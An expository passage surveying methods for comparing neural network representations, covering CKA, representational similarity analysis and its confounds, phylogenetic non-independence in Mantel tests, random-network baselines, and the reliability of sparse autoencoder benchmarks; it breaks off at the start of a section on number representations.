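AI researchers often compare networks with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) lists among the most widely used measures for this purpose. It works with similarities instead of distances. Let *X* be a table with one row of activations per item, after subtracting each column's average, and let *Y* be the same kind of table for the other system. The similarity of items *i* and *j* in *X* is the dot product of their rows, *K*ᵢⱼ = *x*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ. If *L*ᵢⱼ is the corresponding similarity in *Y*, then the linear version of CKA is

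CKA = Σᵢⱼ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ *K*ᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ *L*ᵢⱼ²)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two similarity matrices, with each matrix treated as one long list. It ranges from 0 to 1. The link with RSA is simple, because similarities determine squared Euclidean distances:

‖*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ‖² = *K*ᵢᵢ + *K*ⱼⱼ − 2*K*ᵢⱼ

Rotating all the activations or multiplying them by a constant leaves CKA unchanged. Stretching some directions more than others does change it, and Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argue that it should. They prove that a measure unaffected by any such stretch gives all networks the same score when a layer has at least as many activations as there are items and the items' activation lists are linearly independent.

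They also tested CKA on a problem with an expected answer. They trained ten image-recognition networks with the same ten-layer design but different random starting parameters. For each layer in one network, they used each measure to find the most similar layer in another, and counted the match as correct if both layers were at the same depth. Linear CKA was correct 99.3% of the time. Linear regression, which predicts one layer's activations from the other's, was correct 45.4% of the time. Several versions of canonical correlation analysis, which looks for the combinations of activations that correlate most strongly, were correct between 1.4% and 15.1% of the time. The gap was much smaller for transformers, where every measure did reasonably well. The test assumes that layers at the same depth do similar things, which is plausible for identical designs but hasn't been independently established.

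CKA and plain RSA with Euclidean distances both give most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. If most of the variation in a DNA model's activations distinguishes genes from the DNA between them, and the model records the evolutionary tree in a few directions with little variation, both methods could give a low score even though the activations contain the tree.

### Fitting the distances to the reference

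Fitted RSA looks for such directions. Instead of measuring distances between the original activations, researchers first multiply the activations by a matrix *W*, which projects them into a smaller space. The distance becomes

*d*_W(*i*, *j*) = ‖*W*(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ)‖

and training adjusts *W* to bring these distances as close as possible to the reference, for instance by minimising the sum of (*d*_W(*i*, *j*) − *d*_ref(*i*, *j*))² over all pairs. Like a probe, the method uses the known answers to decide which parts of the activations to read. A success would show that the reference distances are decodable, whereas a high score in plain RSA would mean that they shape the layer's overall geometry.

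This flexibility makes it easy to fit a structure the model never learned. Suppose there are 50 species and the layer has 1,000 activations. Unless the 50 lists of activations are linearly dependent, researchers can choose any 50 points and find a matrix *W* that maps the species to them. If the projected space has enough dimensions, *W* can exactly reproduce any reference distances that points in space can have, including the distances from a tree with its species shuffled.

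Researchers therefore have to score the projection on species that they didn't use to train it. They might train on 40 species and hold out 10. The 50 species form 1,225 pairs, with 780 inside the training group, 45 inside the held-out group, and 400 that contain one species from each. Only the 45 held-out pairs should count towards the score, because the projection has already adjusted the position of the training species in each mixed pair to suit the reference. Holding out random pairs isn't enough for the same reason. If the pairs AB and BC are in the training set, the distance AC is no longer a fair test. Researchers can repeat the procedure with different groups until every species has been held out, and can check that the score falls to chance when they shuffle the reference.

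A more restricted kind of fitting gives each feature a weight that can't be negative. Squared Euclidean distances add up across features, so the fitted matrix is a weighted sum of one matrix per feature:

*d*²(*i*, *j*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ(*x*ᵢₖ − *x*ⱼₖ)²

This can stretch or shrink features but can't rotate the activations. It has 1,000 adjustable numbers in the example above, whereas a projection into 50 dimensions has 50,000. With either method, the scores have to come from held-out items.

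### Testing RSA on known answers

RSA itself needs calibration. Schütt and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, tested its statistics on simulated experiments with known answers. One set of simulations compared two models that were equally good across 1,000 images. Each simulated experiment used only a small sample of those images, so one model could look better by luck. Tests that accounted for differences between people but not for the choice of images often found a significant difference between the models. Their false-positive rate rose with the number of people, reaching 60% with 40 people when it should have been 5%. Adding people made the measurements on the sampled images more precise, so the tests more often detected a difference that held only for those images.

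Researchers can make the same mistake with scientific models. They might train a DNA model 40 times and find that one layer consistently matches the tree better than another on the same 30 species. The repeated training runs would not show whether the result holds for other species.

Schütt and colleagues used a bootstrap to account for the choice of images. They repeatedly drew a new set of images at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculated the scores to see how much they varied. They left out the distance between an image and its own copy, because every model predicts that it is zero. Simply resampling people and images together counts the measurement noise three times, which makes the test too cautious, so they derived a correction. With the correction, the false-positive rate stayed below 5%.

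A more realistic simulation used AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Schütt and colleagues turned the activations from one of its layers into artificial fMRI data and tested whether RSA could identify the layer. With the corrected bootstrap, a wrong layer significantly outperformed the right one in only 0.3% of simulations. They note that the rate would be higher if the competing layers were more alike. The uncertainty estimates were accurate with at least 20 people and 40 images.

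An fMRI voxel averages the activity of many neurons, which changes the distances between patterns. When the analysis ignored this averaging, RSA systematically chose the wrong layer. Letting the amount of averaging vary and scoring the result on held-out data largely solved the problem. Averaging a network's activations over tokens could distort distances in a similar way, so it makes sense to check whether a result holds when the activations are combined in other ways.

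The Kriegeskorte Lab at Columbia University and its collaborators have collected these methods in rsatoolbox, a free Python package they described in 2025. The package also includes correlations that allow for the dependence between distances. An error in the pattern for A affects the distances AB, AC and AD, but an ordinary correlation treats them as independent. The "whitened" versions adjust how much each distance contributes, using the expected relationships between the errors. If the noise is independent and equally strong for every item, the whitened cosine similarity used in neuroscience is equivalent to linear CKA, which AI researchers use. In Schütt and colleagues' tests on recordings from mice, whitening helped on average, but not for every brain area.

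If a theory predicts only the order of the distances, the package's developers recommend a rank correlation that handles ties properly. If it predicts their actual proportions, including which distances should be zero, a whitened cosine similarity makes better use of the data, provided the distances are free of noise or cross-validated. When some items have noisier patterns than others, cross-validation is necessary, and it requires repeated measurements. Without repeated measurements, even the order of the distances may be wrong, and the developers recommend designing a different experiment.

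## How representational similarity analysis misleads

Cross-validation, bootstraps and noise ceilings deal with errors from noisy measurements or too few items. RSA can mislead even when researchers have measured every distance perfectly. A distance matrix records how far apart the items are, but not which of their properties determine those distances. Two systems can therefore have similar matrices because they respond to the same property, or because they respond to different properties that vary together. Systems that compute the same thing can also have different matrices.

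### Different systems with matching distances

In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) built pairs of systems they knew to be different and showed that RSA could still score them as highly similar. In their simplest case, each item is a point on a plane. The similarity of two items depends only on the straight-line distance between them in one system, and only on the angle between them, measured from the origin, in the other.

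They first scattered 50 points around (1, 8) and 50 around (8, 1). These centres are 9.9 units and about 76 degrees apart. Points in the same cluster are close together and lie in nearly the same direction from the origin, while points in different clusters are far apart and lie in different directions, so the two matrices were highly correlated. They then used clusters around (1, 1) and (8, 8). These centres are also 9.9 units apart, but they lie in the same direction, and the correlation was low.

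Dujmović and colleagues call the high score in the first test a mimic effect, because the distances in one system resemble those in a system that works differently. They call the change in score between the tests a modulation effect. The systems stayed the same, and the score changed only because the researchers chose different items.

The same thing happened with realistic networks. The team trained VGG-16, an image-recognition network, on small photographs in ten categories, such as dogs and ships. They then trained other copies on the same photographs with one pixel changed in each. The pixel's position indicated the category. The normally trained network ignored the pixel, but the other copies learned to rely on it. They classified the altered photographs perfectly but did little better than chance on the originals.

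For one group of copies, the researchers chose the ten positions so that the distances between them had a rank correlation above 0.9 with the distances between categories in the normal network. On the altered photographs, the RSA score between the normal network and these copies was about as high as the score between two normal networks. The scores were much lower for copies whose distances were unrelated or negatively related to those in the normal network.

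The team also compared networks with recordings from a macaque brain region involved in recognising objects. A network that relied on a small white patch matched the recordings as well as a network trained on natural images did.

In the last experiment, the researchers placed the pixels using only the hierarchy of the categories. They had copied the earlier layout from the system they wanted to imitate, which may make those confounds seem too contrived to matter. This time, they put the pixels for living things near one another and away from those for objects, with the pixels for human and animal faces closer together than those for bodies. Networks that relied on these pixels matched recordings from the human brain as well as a normal network did. Random positions gave significantly lower scores.

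This matters for scientific testbeds because an evolutionary tree is also a hierarchy. If species inherit a property and it changes slowly, as DNA composition often does, then the distances between species on that property will partly match their distances on the tree.

Dujmović and colleagues write that mistakenly inferring similar mechanisms from a high score is "not just possible but also probable". Their experiments support "possible" better than "probable", because they deliberately introduced the confounds. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether similar confounds explain any published result.

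Cross-validation doesn't remove this problem, since the held-out items usually contain the same confound. Researchers can statistically adjust for a confound, but only if they have thought to measure it. A better remedy is to choose items for which the competing explanations predict different distances, as with the clusters at (1, 1) and (8, 8). This is easier with photographs, which researchers can edit freely, than with species. Biologists can look for distant relatives with similar DNA composition, but there may be few of them. They can also edit a DNA sequence, but the edited sequence no longer belongs to a species with a known place on the evolutionary tree.

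### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Two networks can also look alike only because they received the same inputs. Similar photographs tend to produce similar activations in the early layers of almost any network, including one with random parameters.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, demonstrated this with ResNet-18, another image-recognition network. They made two random networks by adding strong noise to every parameter of a trained one. The two networks' first-layer activations for 20 photographs had a CKA score of 0.99. A trained ResNet and a copy with some further training scored only 0.95, although they should have had more in common than the random pair.

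Their correction subtracts the part of each similarity matrix that the inputs can predict. If *K* is the similarity matrix for a layer and *K*⁰ is the matrix for the raw pixels, they replace *K* with

*K* − α*K*⁰

and choose α to make the remainder as small as possible, in the least-squares sense. They then calculate CKA from the remainders for the two networks. This reduced the score for the random networks to 0.43 and the score for the trained ones to 0.72, so the trained pair now came out as more alike.

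In a larger test, they compared a ResNet trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with 50 ResNets trained on a smaller collection. They counted how many of these 50 pairs were significantly more alike than pairs of random networks. The table shows the results for random networks made by shuffling the weights in each layer of a trained network. Each block contains two or three layers.

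| Block | CKA | Corrected CKA | RSA | Corrected RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 88% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 8% |
| 4 | 28% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 and 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The correction helped in the early blocks but did almost nothing after the fourth, possibly because it assumes a linear relationship between pixel similarity and activation similarity. Cui and colleagues found that a curved relationship fitted the deepest layers slightly better. But the networks had learned to recognise different sets of categories, so their later layers may really have had little in common. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

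With a DNA model, subtracting the sequence similarities could remove part of what researchers are looking for. The model can learn about ancestry only from the sequences, so the similarities between them already reflect some of the tree. A corrected score near zero would mean only that the layer's distances match the tree no better than the sequence similarities do, and the layer could still contain the whole tree.

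### Strong features can hide weak ones

RSA can also give low similarity scores to networks that compute the same thing. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to answer two questions about lists of 32 zeros and ones. The easy question was whether one particular number was a 1, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd.

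The networks learned to answer both questions perfectly on new lists, and they computed each answer as a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer. But *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy answer explained over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one only about 5%. Moving the activations far enough in the direction for either answer reversed that answer for every list without changing the other, so the difference in variance wasn't because the networks made less use of the hard answer.

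A simplified calculation shows how much this can affect RSA. Suppose the two answers are independent, each is "yes" half the time, and nothing else affects the activations. The squared distance between two lists is then

*d*² = *aE* + *bH*

where *E* is 1 if the lists have different easy answers and 0 if they have the same one, and *H* does the same for the hard answer. If the easy answer explains ten times as much variance, then *a* = 10*b*. The correlation between *d*² and *H* is

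*b* / √(*a*² + *b*²) = 1/√101 ≈ 0.10

while the correlation between *d*² and *E* is 0.995. Researchers who used the hard answer as their reference would get a score of 0.10 for something the network computes perfectly.

Comparisons between networks can be just as misleading. In the 2024 experiments, two networks that both computed hard answers could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones. Using cosine distance instead of Euclidean distance made little difference.

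Lampinen and colleagues found two main reasons for the imbalance. Networks learn easy features first, and features learned earlier tend to take up more of the variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The second reason is that there are more ways to compute a hard feature. To check whether exactly one of A and B is true, for example, a network could check that at least one is true and that they aren't both true, or it could check whether either "A without B" or "B without A" holds. Both methods give the right answer, but their intermediate steps produce different patterns in the activations.

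This also affects the noise ceiling, which researchers estimate from how well different people's distance matrices agree. If two people compute the same thing in different ways, the difference counts as noise, so a model could reach the ceiling while leaving out part of the computation. In an example from Lampinen and colleagues, some artificial networks did several easy tasks and others did several hard ones. The hard-task networks matched the easy-task networks better than they matched one another, even though the easy-task networks couldn't do the hard tasks.

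Researchers can't correct for this by assuming that simple features always dominate. When ResNets learned to classify pictures of single objects, shape explained more of the variance than colour did, although colour was easier to learn. Fitted RSA works better because it can detect features that explain little of the variance.

In principle, distance measures could miss a system's computation entirely. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The encrypted numbers look random, so the distances between them reveal almost nothing about the calculation.

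### Symmetries in the inputs

A network can encode the same information in several equally good ways, and these can produce different distance matrices. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) illustrates this with four artificial neurons that encode a compass direction. Each neuron responds most strongly to its preferred direction, less to directions on either side, and not at all to directions 90 degrees or more away. The preferred directions are 90 degrees apart.

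If the neurons prefer north, east, south and west, each of these directions activates exactly one neuron. The activation patterns for any two of the directions are then √2 apart, so north is as far from east as it is from south. If all the preferences turn by 45 degrees, each of the four directions activates two neurons equally, and north and east share one active neuron. The distance between north and east falls to 1, while north and south remain √2 apart.

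In both versions, a weighted sum of the activations can recover every direction exactly. For these four directions, however, only the second version's distance matrix shows that north is closer to east than to south.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that turning the inputs leaves all the similarities between activation patterns unchanged only if it rotates or reflects those patterns. Engineers can design networks that meet this condition, but ordinary networks needn't meet it. In simulations, continued training could make a network drift between equivalent versions, changing its similarity matrix but not its function. The versions are equivalent only for tasks that treat all directions alike, so the choice of version may matter if a network has to recognise north in particular.

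Similar symmetries are common in physics and chemistry. Rotating an entire planetary system doesn't change the strength of the forces in it, and rotating a molecule doesn't make it a different molecule. Two training runs could therefore get different RSA scores on a small set of orbits even if the networks had learned the same physics.

Researchers can avoid this problem when the reference distances have the same symmetry. Suppose they test all 360 whole-degree directions, and the reference distance depends only on the angle between two directions. Turning the network's preferences by 45 degrees then moves each distance to another pair with the same angle between them, so the correlation with the reference doesn't change. The problem remains when researchers compare two networks directly, because the networks' distances for individual pairs can still differ.

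### Related species are not independent

The Mantel test shuffles the names of the items, which makes sense only if the names are interchangeable. Species names are not, because species inherit much of their biology from common ancestors.

Felsenstein (1985), in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, explained why this matters with an example of 40 species that form two groups of 20 close relatives. Two traits are unrelated within each group, but one group's ancestor happened to have higher values of both. A plot of all 40 species shows two clusters, and a line through them suggests that the traits are related. An ordinary regression found a significant relationship (*p* < 0.05), although the data contained closer to 3 independent points than 40. A rank correlation was nearly significant too.

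The same problem affects biological AI models. Arcadia Science's *Phylogenies and biological foundation models* (2025) estimates that the effective number of independent sequences in large protein families averages about 41% of the actual number. The report also describes a test of the protein model ProGen3 that compared strict and relaxed filtering of similar sequences from the training data. The advantage of relaxed filtering was more than four times as large on test sequences with 90% similarity to the training data as on those with 30% similarity. For fitted RSA, this suggests that researchers should hold out whole branches of the tree rather than random species, whose close relatives will often remain in the training set.

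The Mantel test fails when shared ancestry shapes both sets of distances. Shuffling the names removes any link between the two matrices, as intended, but also destroys the pattern of similarity among relatives in the shuffled one. The test therefore compares the real correlation with correlations from unrealistic data, and these tend to be too close to zero.

Guillot and Rousset (2011), in *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, measured the effect with places on a map instead of species. They simulated pairs of unrelated variables, each of which tended to have similar values at nearby places. A test at the 5% level should find a relationship in 5% of such pairs. With 50 places and the strongest spatial pattern, the false-positive rate was between 25% and 40%. With 200 places, it reached 55%. In a more realistic simulation using the actual elevations of 196 sites in Cameroon, the rate was 27.5%.

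Researchers often try to solve this problem with a partial Mantel test, which adjusts for a third distance matrix, in this case the distances between the places. This didn't help much, because the test removes only the part of each matrix that is a linear function of those distances, and much of the spatial pattern remains. Guillot and Rousset note the same problem with traits that follow an evolutionary tree.

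In *Poor Statistical Performance of the Mantel Test in Phylogenetic Comparative Analyses*, Harmon and Glor (2010) simulated evolutionary trees of 5 to 50 species and let two traits evolve independently on each. A partial Mantel test that adjusted for distance on the tree still found a relationship between the traits about 20% of the time.

But the ordinary Mantel test had a correct false-positive rate when Harmon and Glor used it to test whether a single trait followed the phylogenetic tree. Quilodrán, Currat and Montoya-Burgos (2023), in *Benchmarking the Mantel test and derived methods*, similarly found that the test works when at most one of the two variables has a spatial pattern.

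Researchers can use the Mantel test to check whether a DNA model's activations are related to the evolutionary tree at all. A positive result wouldn't be very surprising, since related species have similar DNA and similar inputs tend to produce similar activations. But researchers can't safely use the test to check whether the activations also track a trait such as oxygen tolerance in bacteria. Both the activations and oxygen tolerance are likely to follow the tree, so the test could give a positive result even if the model had learned nothing about oxygen.

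Felsenstein's solution was to compare differences between species instead of the species themselves. If two species split from a common ancestor, the difference between them depends only on what has changed since then. Biologists calculate

(*X*₁ − *X*₂) / √(*v*₁ + *v*₂)

where *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the trait values and *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the lengths of the two branches since the split. They then estimate the ancestor's value and repeat the process further down the tree. For *n* species, this gives *n* − 1 independent contrasts. The method assumes that the tree is correct and that traits change in small random steps. It suits a trait such as oxygen tolerance, which each species has by itself, but it can't test a match with the tree's distances directly.

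For data that exist only as distances, Harmon and Glor tried a version of the partial Mantel test that swaps close relatives more often than distant ones. This version brought the false-positive rate back to about 5% but missed more real relationships than independent contrasts did.

### What defenders of the method recommend

Several critics defend RSA for some uses. Dujmović and colleagues write that their results "are not an indictment of RSA per se". They object mainly to comparisons between two complex systems, such as a brain and an artificial network, when researchers don't know what determines the distances in either. They recommend using reference matrices that each express a specific hypothesis, such as that images are far apart if they differ in brightness. Scientific testbeds meet this condition because researchers know how they obtained the distances on an evolutionary tree,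 though they still don't know what determines the distances in the model.

Researchers can learn more by comparing the model's representations with several reference matrices. For a DNA model, one matrix could contain distances on the evolutionary tree and another differences in DNA composition. If the tree distances fit better, composition alone is less likely to explain the representations. The comparison is most informative when the two matrices differ a lot, so researchers should choose species for which they do.

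Partial correlation is another common suggestion. If the model's distances have a correlation *r*ₘₜ with the tree and *r*ₘ꜀ with a confound, and the tree and the confound have a correlation *r*ₜ꜀, then the partial correlation between the model and the tree is

(*r*ₘₜ − *r*ₘ꜀*r*ₜ꜀) / √((1 − *r*ₘ꜀²)(1 − *r*ₜ꜀²))

Suppose the model tracks only the confound, with *r*ₘ꜀ = 0.7, *r*ₜ꜀ = 0.8 and *r*ₘₜ = 0.56. The partial correlation between model and tree, controlling for the confound, is zero, as it should be. If researchers measure the confound imperfectly, *r*ₘ꜀ might fall to 0.56 and *r*ₜ꜀ to 0.64. The partial correlation then rises to 0.32, and the model seems to have learned something about the tree that the confound doesn't explain. A curved relationship between the distances can have the same effect.

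The developers of RSA have also improved its statistics. The bootstrap of Schütt and colleagues helps show whether a result would hold for other items of the same kind, but if those items contain the same confound, the result will hold for them too. The bootstrap also treats items as independent draws, but closely related species aren't independent.

Neuroscientists and biologists have reached different conclusions about shuffling labels. Nili and colleagues call the test "definitely valid" for comparing distance matrices, and it is valid if the items are interchangeable. But the images in neuroscience experiments often belong to a hierarchy of categories, so they may not be interchangeable, just as species are not.

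Some biologists also think that critics have underestimated the Mantel test's ability to detect real relationships. Hardy and Pavoine (2012) replied to Harmon and Glor with simulations showing that this ability depends on how researchers measure distance. Quilodrán and colleagues found that much of the test's weakness comes from converting measurements of individual objects into distances. When they gave two such measurements a correlation of 0.5 and converted them, the test detected the relationship in about half of the simulations with 25 objects. When they set the same correlation directly between the distances, the test detected it essentially every time. These replies don't address the false positives that arise when closely related or neighboring objects have similar values on both variables.

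A more philosophical defence is that a representation gets its meaning from its relationships with other representations. On this view, two systems represent a set of items in the same way if the distances between their representations match, whatever properties the systems respond to. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the match may disappear when researchers choose other items. The view also leaves out differences that matter to many researchers, such as whether a system recognises objects by their shape or by how shiny they are.

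### Reading a score on a testbed

Suppose that one layer of a DNA model scores 0.6 against the evolutionary tree. For these species and this measure of distance, species that are farther apart on the tree then tend to be farther apart in the layer. If an untrained copy scores 0.55, most of that pattern probably comes from the input and the network's design. If the untrained copy scores 0.1, training has made the layer's distances more like the tree's, but the model could still have learned a different property that produces similar distances.

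Researchers can rule out such properties by testing species for which those properties and the tree predict different distances. Each property they rule out strengthens the evidence that the layer's distances reflect ancestry. They would still need to intervene on the activations to show that the model uses this information. If the original score had been 0.1, they would need to fit a projection and test it on held-out branches before concluding that the layer doesn't encode the tree.

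Calibrating RSA also requires cases where it should not find a match, such as the networks that relied on a single pixel, which definitely didn't recognise objects as a normal network does. RSA scored these networks near the ceiling with one arrangement of pixels and much lower with others, so a false-positive rate for RSA applies only to the kind of items and confounds used to measure it.

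## Untrained networks, simple baselines and interventions

Probes and SAEs, like RSA, can find structure that a model didn't learn. This structure may come from chance, the inputs or the network's design. Researchers can check by running the same tool on something that can't have learned the structure, such as a network with random parameters. If the tool finds the same structure there, finding it in the trained model is not evidence of learning.

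### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found voxels in which the signal significantly predicted the emotional situations. The analysis tested each voxel separately without correcting for the number of tests. If 10,000 voxels contain only noise, a test with a false-positive rate of 5% will flag about 500 of them.

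*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that AI researchers make similar false discoveries. Its simplest example is a BERT model with random parameters, which has learned nothing about language. The team gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and tested whether the main patterns of variation in each layer correlated with the reviewer's opinion. Some correlations were nominally significant, and a probe trained on the activations did better than chance.

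Correcting for the number of tests should remove chance correlations, but it won't remove real effects that have nothing to do with training. A network with random weights still gives each word its own pattern of activations, so a probe can learn that the pattern for "awful" tends to appear in bad reviews. To find out what training contributed, researchers have to compare the trained network with random networks as well as with guessing.

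The proposed test works much like the Mantel test, except that it randomises the network instead of the labels. Researchers make *B* copies of the network with random parameters, run the whole analysis on each copy and calculate

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1)

where *k* is the number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network. With 20 copies, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/21, or 0.048.

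The team tried this on three probing experiments, each with 100 random copies. In the first, a probe predicted the opinion in film reviews from BERT's activations. Every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random copies. In the second, the probe identified parts of speech, and only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies.

The third experiment tested whether Pythia-160m, a small language model, contains a map of the world. A probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations for their names. This time the team kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer, and randomised only the layers above them. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, compared with about 38% after the random layers. The trained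 layers slightly improved the map, and by the end of the network they were clearly better than the random ones. Most of the map was therefore already in the embeddings. Training also produces the embeddings, so this version of the test measures only what the layers add.

A correction for random networks doesn't solve a deeper problem, which is that several incompatible explanations may fit the same network. To make this precise, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers first state which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider and how they will measure errors. The error of an explanation *e* is then

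*L*(*e*) = average over questions *q* of *D*(*a*(*q*), *S*ₑ(*q*))

where *a*(*q*) is the correct answer for the network, *S*ₑ(*q*) is the answer that the explanation predicts, and *D* measures the difference between them. For a linear probe, the questions ask for a property of each input, the candidate explanations are all the linear functions of the activations, and the error is the share of wrong answers. If exactly one explanation has the lowest error, the problem is identifiable. Otherwise, the paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits equally well.

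Suppose a network copies its input, which is 0 or 1, to two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either copy is 1. Setting either copy to 0 leaves the output unchanged, because the other still holds the input. Researchers could therefore make equally good cases that A or B does the computation. But when the input is 0, setting either copy to 1 changes the output to 1, which shows that both copies affect it. In a large network, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish between the explanations.

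The paper doesn't apply these demands to exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses. They do apply to a scientific testbed, because its purpose is to test a tool.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on SAEs. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made several versions of each. In one, they replaced all the parameters with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. In another, they kept the trained embeddings and randomised everything else. A third was the model as it was before training. As a control, they took the trained model and gave every token a new random embedding each time it appeared.

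They trained SAEs on all these versions and scored 100 features from each SAE. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote a description of what the passages that activated a feature had in common. It then used the description to predict whether highlighted words in other passages activated the feature. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance.

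A high score therefore shows only that a feature responds consistently to something a person could describe, which may be a single word. In the randomised networks, for example, one feature responded to "small" and another to "tasks". Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of the trained models, as it should if the features become more abstract, but in the randomised networks the features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. So the SAEs found different kinds of features in the trained and randomised networks, but the usual score didn't distinguish them.

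Random networks may produce such tidy features because text is already sparse: any passage contains only a few of the many possible words. If the activations are a combination of a few directions,

*h* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

then multiplying them by a random matrix *W* gives

*Wh* = *f*₁(*Wd*₁) + *f*₂(*Wd*₂) + …

The directions have changed, but the same few features are active. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, and in small simulations these seemed to preserve or even increase the sparsity. If this explanation is right, the SAE describes the random network correctly, but it is a mistake to attribute what it finds to training.

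There are two exceptions to the pattern. Randomised versions of the smaller Pythia models scored noticeably lower than those of the larger ones. Karvonen and colleagues also found that SAEs did considerably better on a trained chess model than on one with random weights. Heap and colleagues attribute the chess result to differences between chess and language data, but the scoring method may also have contributed. Karvonen and colleagues compared the features with the position on the board, which a model has to work out from many moves, so a feature that responds to one particular move would seldom score well. If the scoring method did contribute, scientific testbeds should use facts that can't be read from a small part of the input.

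Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the language model. They trained ordinary SAEs and three restricted kinds on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The first kind had a frozen decoder, so its feature directions stayed random while the encoder learned when to activate them. The second had a frozen encoder, so each feature responded to a random pattern. In the third, "soft-frozen" kind, the feature directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

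The soft-frozen SAEs did almost as well as the ordinary ones. In one comparison, they explained 79% of the variation in the activations, while the ordinary SAEs explained 85%. In another, which scored how well a language model could describe the features, they got 0.88 and the ordinary SAEs got 0.90. They also did about as well at editing facts. In this test, researchers try to make the model place Paris in Japan by copying feature values from Tokyo, without changing other facts about Paris, such as its language.

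But the soft-frozen directions aren't very random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by 37 degrees, and 36% of its squared length can then come from what it has learned. The strictly frozen SAEs are a better test, and they did worse than the ordinary SAEs on two measures, so those measures do detect some learning. The strictly frozen SAEs explained only 58% to 60% of the variation and scored about 0.6 for editing facts, compared with about 0.73 for the ordinary SAEs.

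The least informative measure was the accuracy with which the best single feature predicts a known concept, such as a person's profession or the language of a text. This is also the measure that researchers might most want to use in a testbed. In one comparison, an SAE with random directions scored 0.70, the same as an ordinary SAE, when guessing would give 0.50. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match a concept by luck. A researcher who searches an SAE for the feature that best matches a known gene or chemical group faces the same risk.

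An SAE can also miss real features that are rare. In the earlier test on artificial activations, the three worst types of SAE recovered few features besides the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common, but 43% when some were much rarer than others.

### Whether SAE benchmarks are reliable

Researchers often use SAEBench, a collection of standard tests, to choose between SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of its measures. Chanin repeated each measurement on the same SAE to see how much the score varied, and followed SAEs through training, when a good measure should rise. Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations made from 16,384 known features and compared their scores with how well they had recovered those features.

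Two measures did badly. Spurious Correlation Removal starts with a probe trained on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men. Researchers delete the SAE features most closely associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. Targeted Probe Perturbation deletes the features associated with one concept and checks that a probe for that concept gets worse while probes for other concepts don't. When Chanin deleted 500 features at a time, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made the SAEs worse.

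The artificial activations made it possible to include a perfect SAE, built from the true features. With the standard setting of ten deleted features, the perfect SAE ranked below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on Spurious Correlation Removal. At the same setting, Targeted Probe Perturbation scores had a correlation of −0.03 with how closely an SAE's features matched the true ones.

The most reliable measure was a version of sparse probing, which tests how well a few features can identify a concept. This version uses 113 datasets instead of the original five, and its score varied by only about 0.2% between repeated measurements. On the artificial activations, sparse probing scores correlated with feature quality at between 0.48 and 0.87, depending on the task. But they were poor at separating good SAEs from better ones. In one task, nearly every trained SAE scored above 99%, although the average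 similarity between their features and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Small improvements are even harder to detect. Chanin compared four variants of one SAE design, training each from three random starting points. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished differences between the variants from random variation, and four of those seven just measure how accurately the SAE reconstructs the activations.

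Korznikov and colleagues found that random directions did as well as learned ones on tests like sparse probing. These results are compatible because a measure can put trained SAEs in roughly the right order and still give a high score to an SAE with random parts. Even the best measure therefore needs a random baseline.

Chanin couldn't use artificial activations to check the measures that rely on written descriptions or on editing facts, because artificial features have no meaning that words can describe. Scientific models could help, since their inputs have established descriptions, but nobody has a complete list of the features such a model has learned.

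### Number patterns in raw text

An untrained network shows what comes from the inputs and the network's design, but not whether a trained model has learned something useful or merely copied a superficial statistic from its training data. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a clear example of this in how language models represent numbers.

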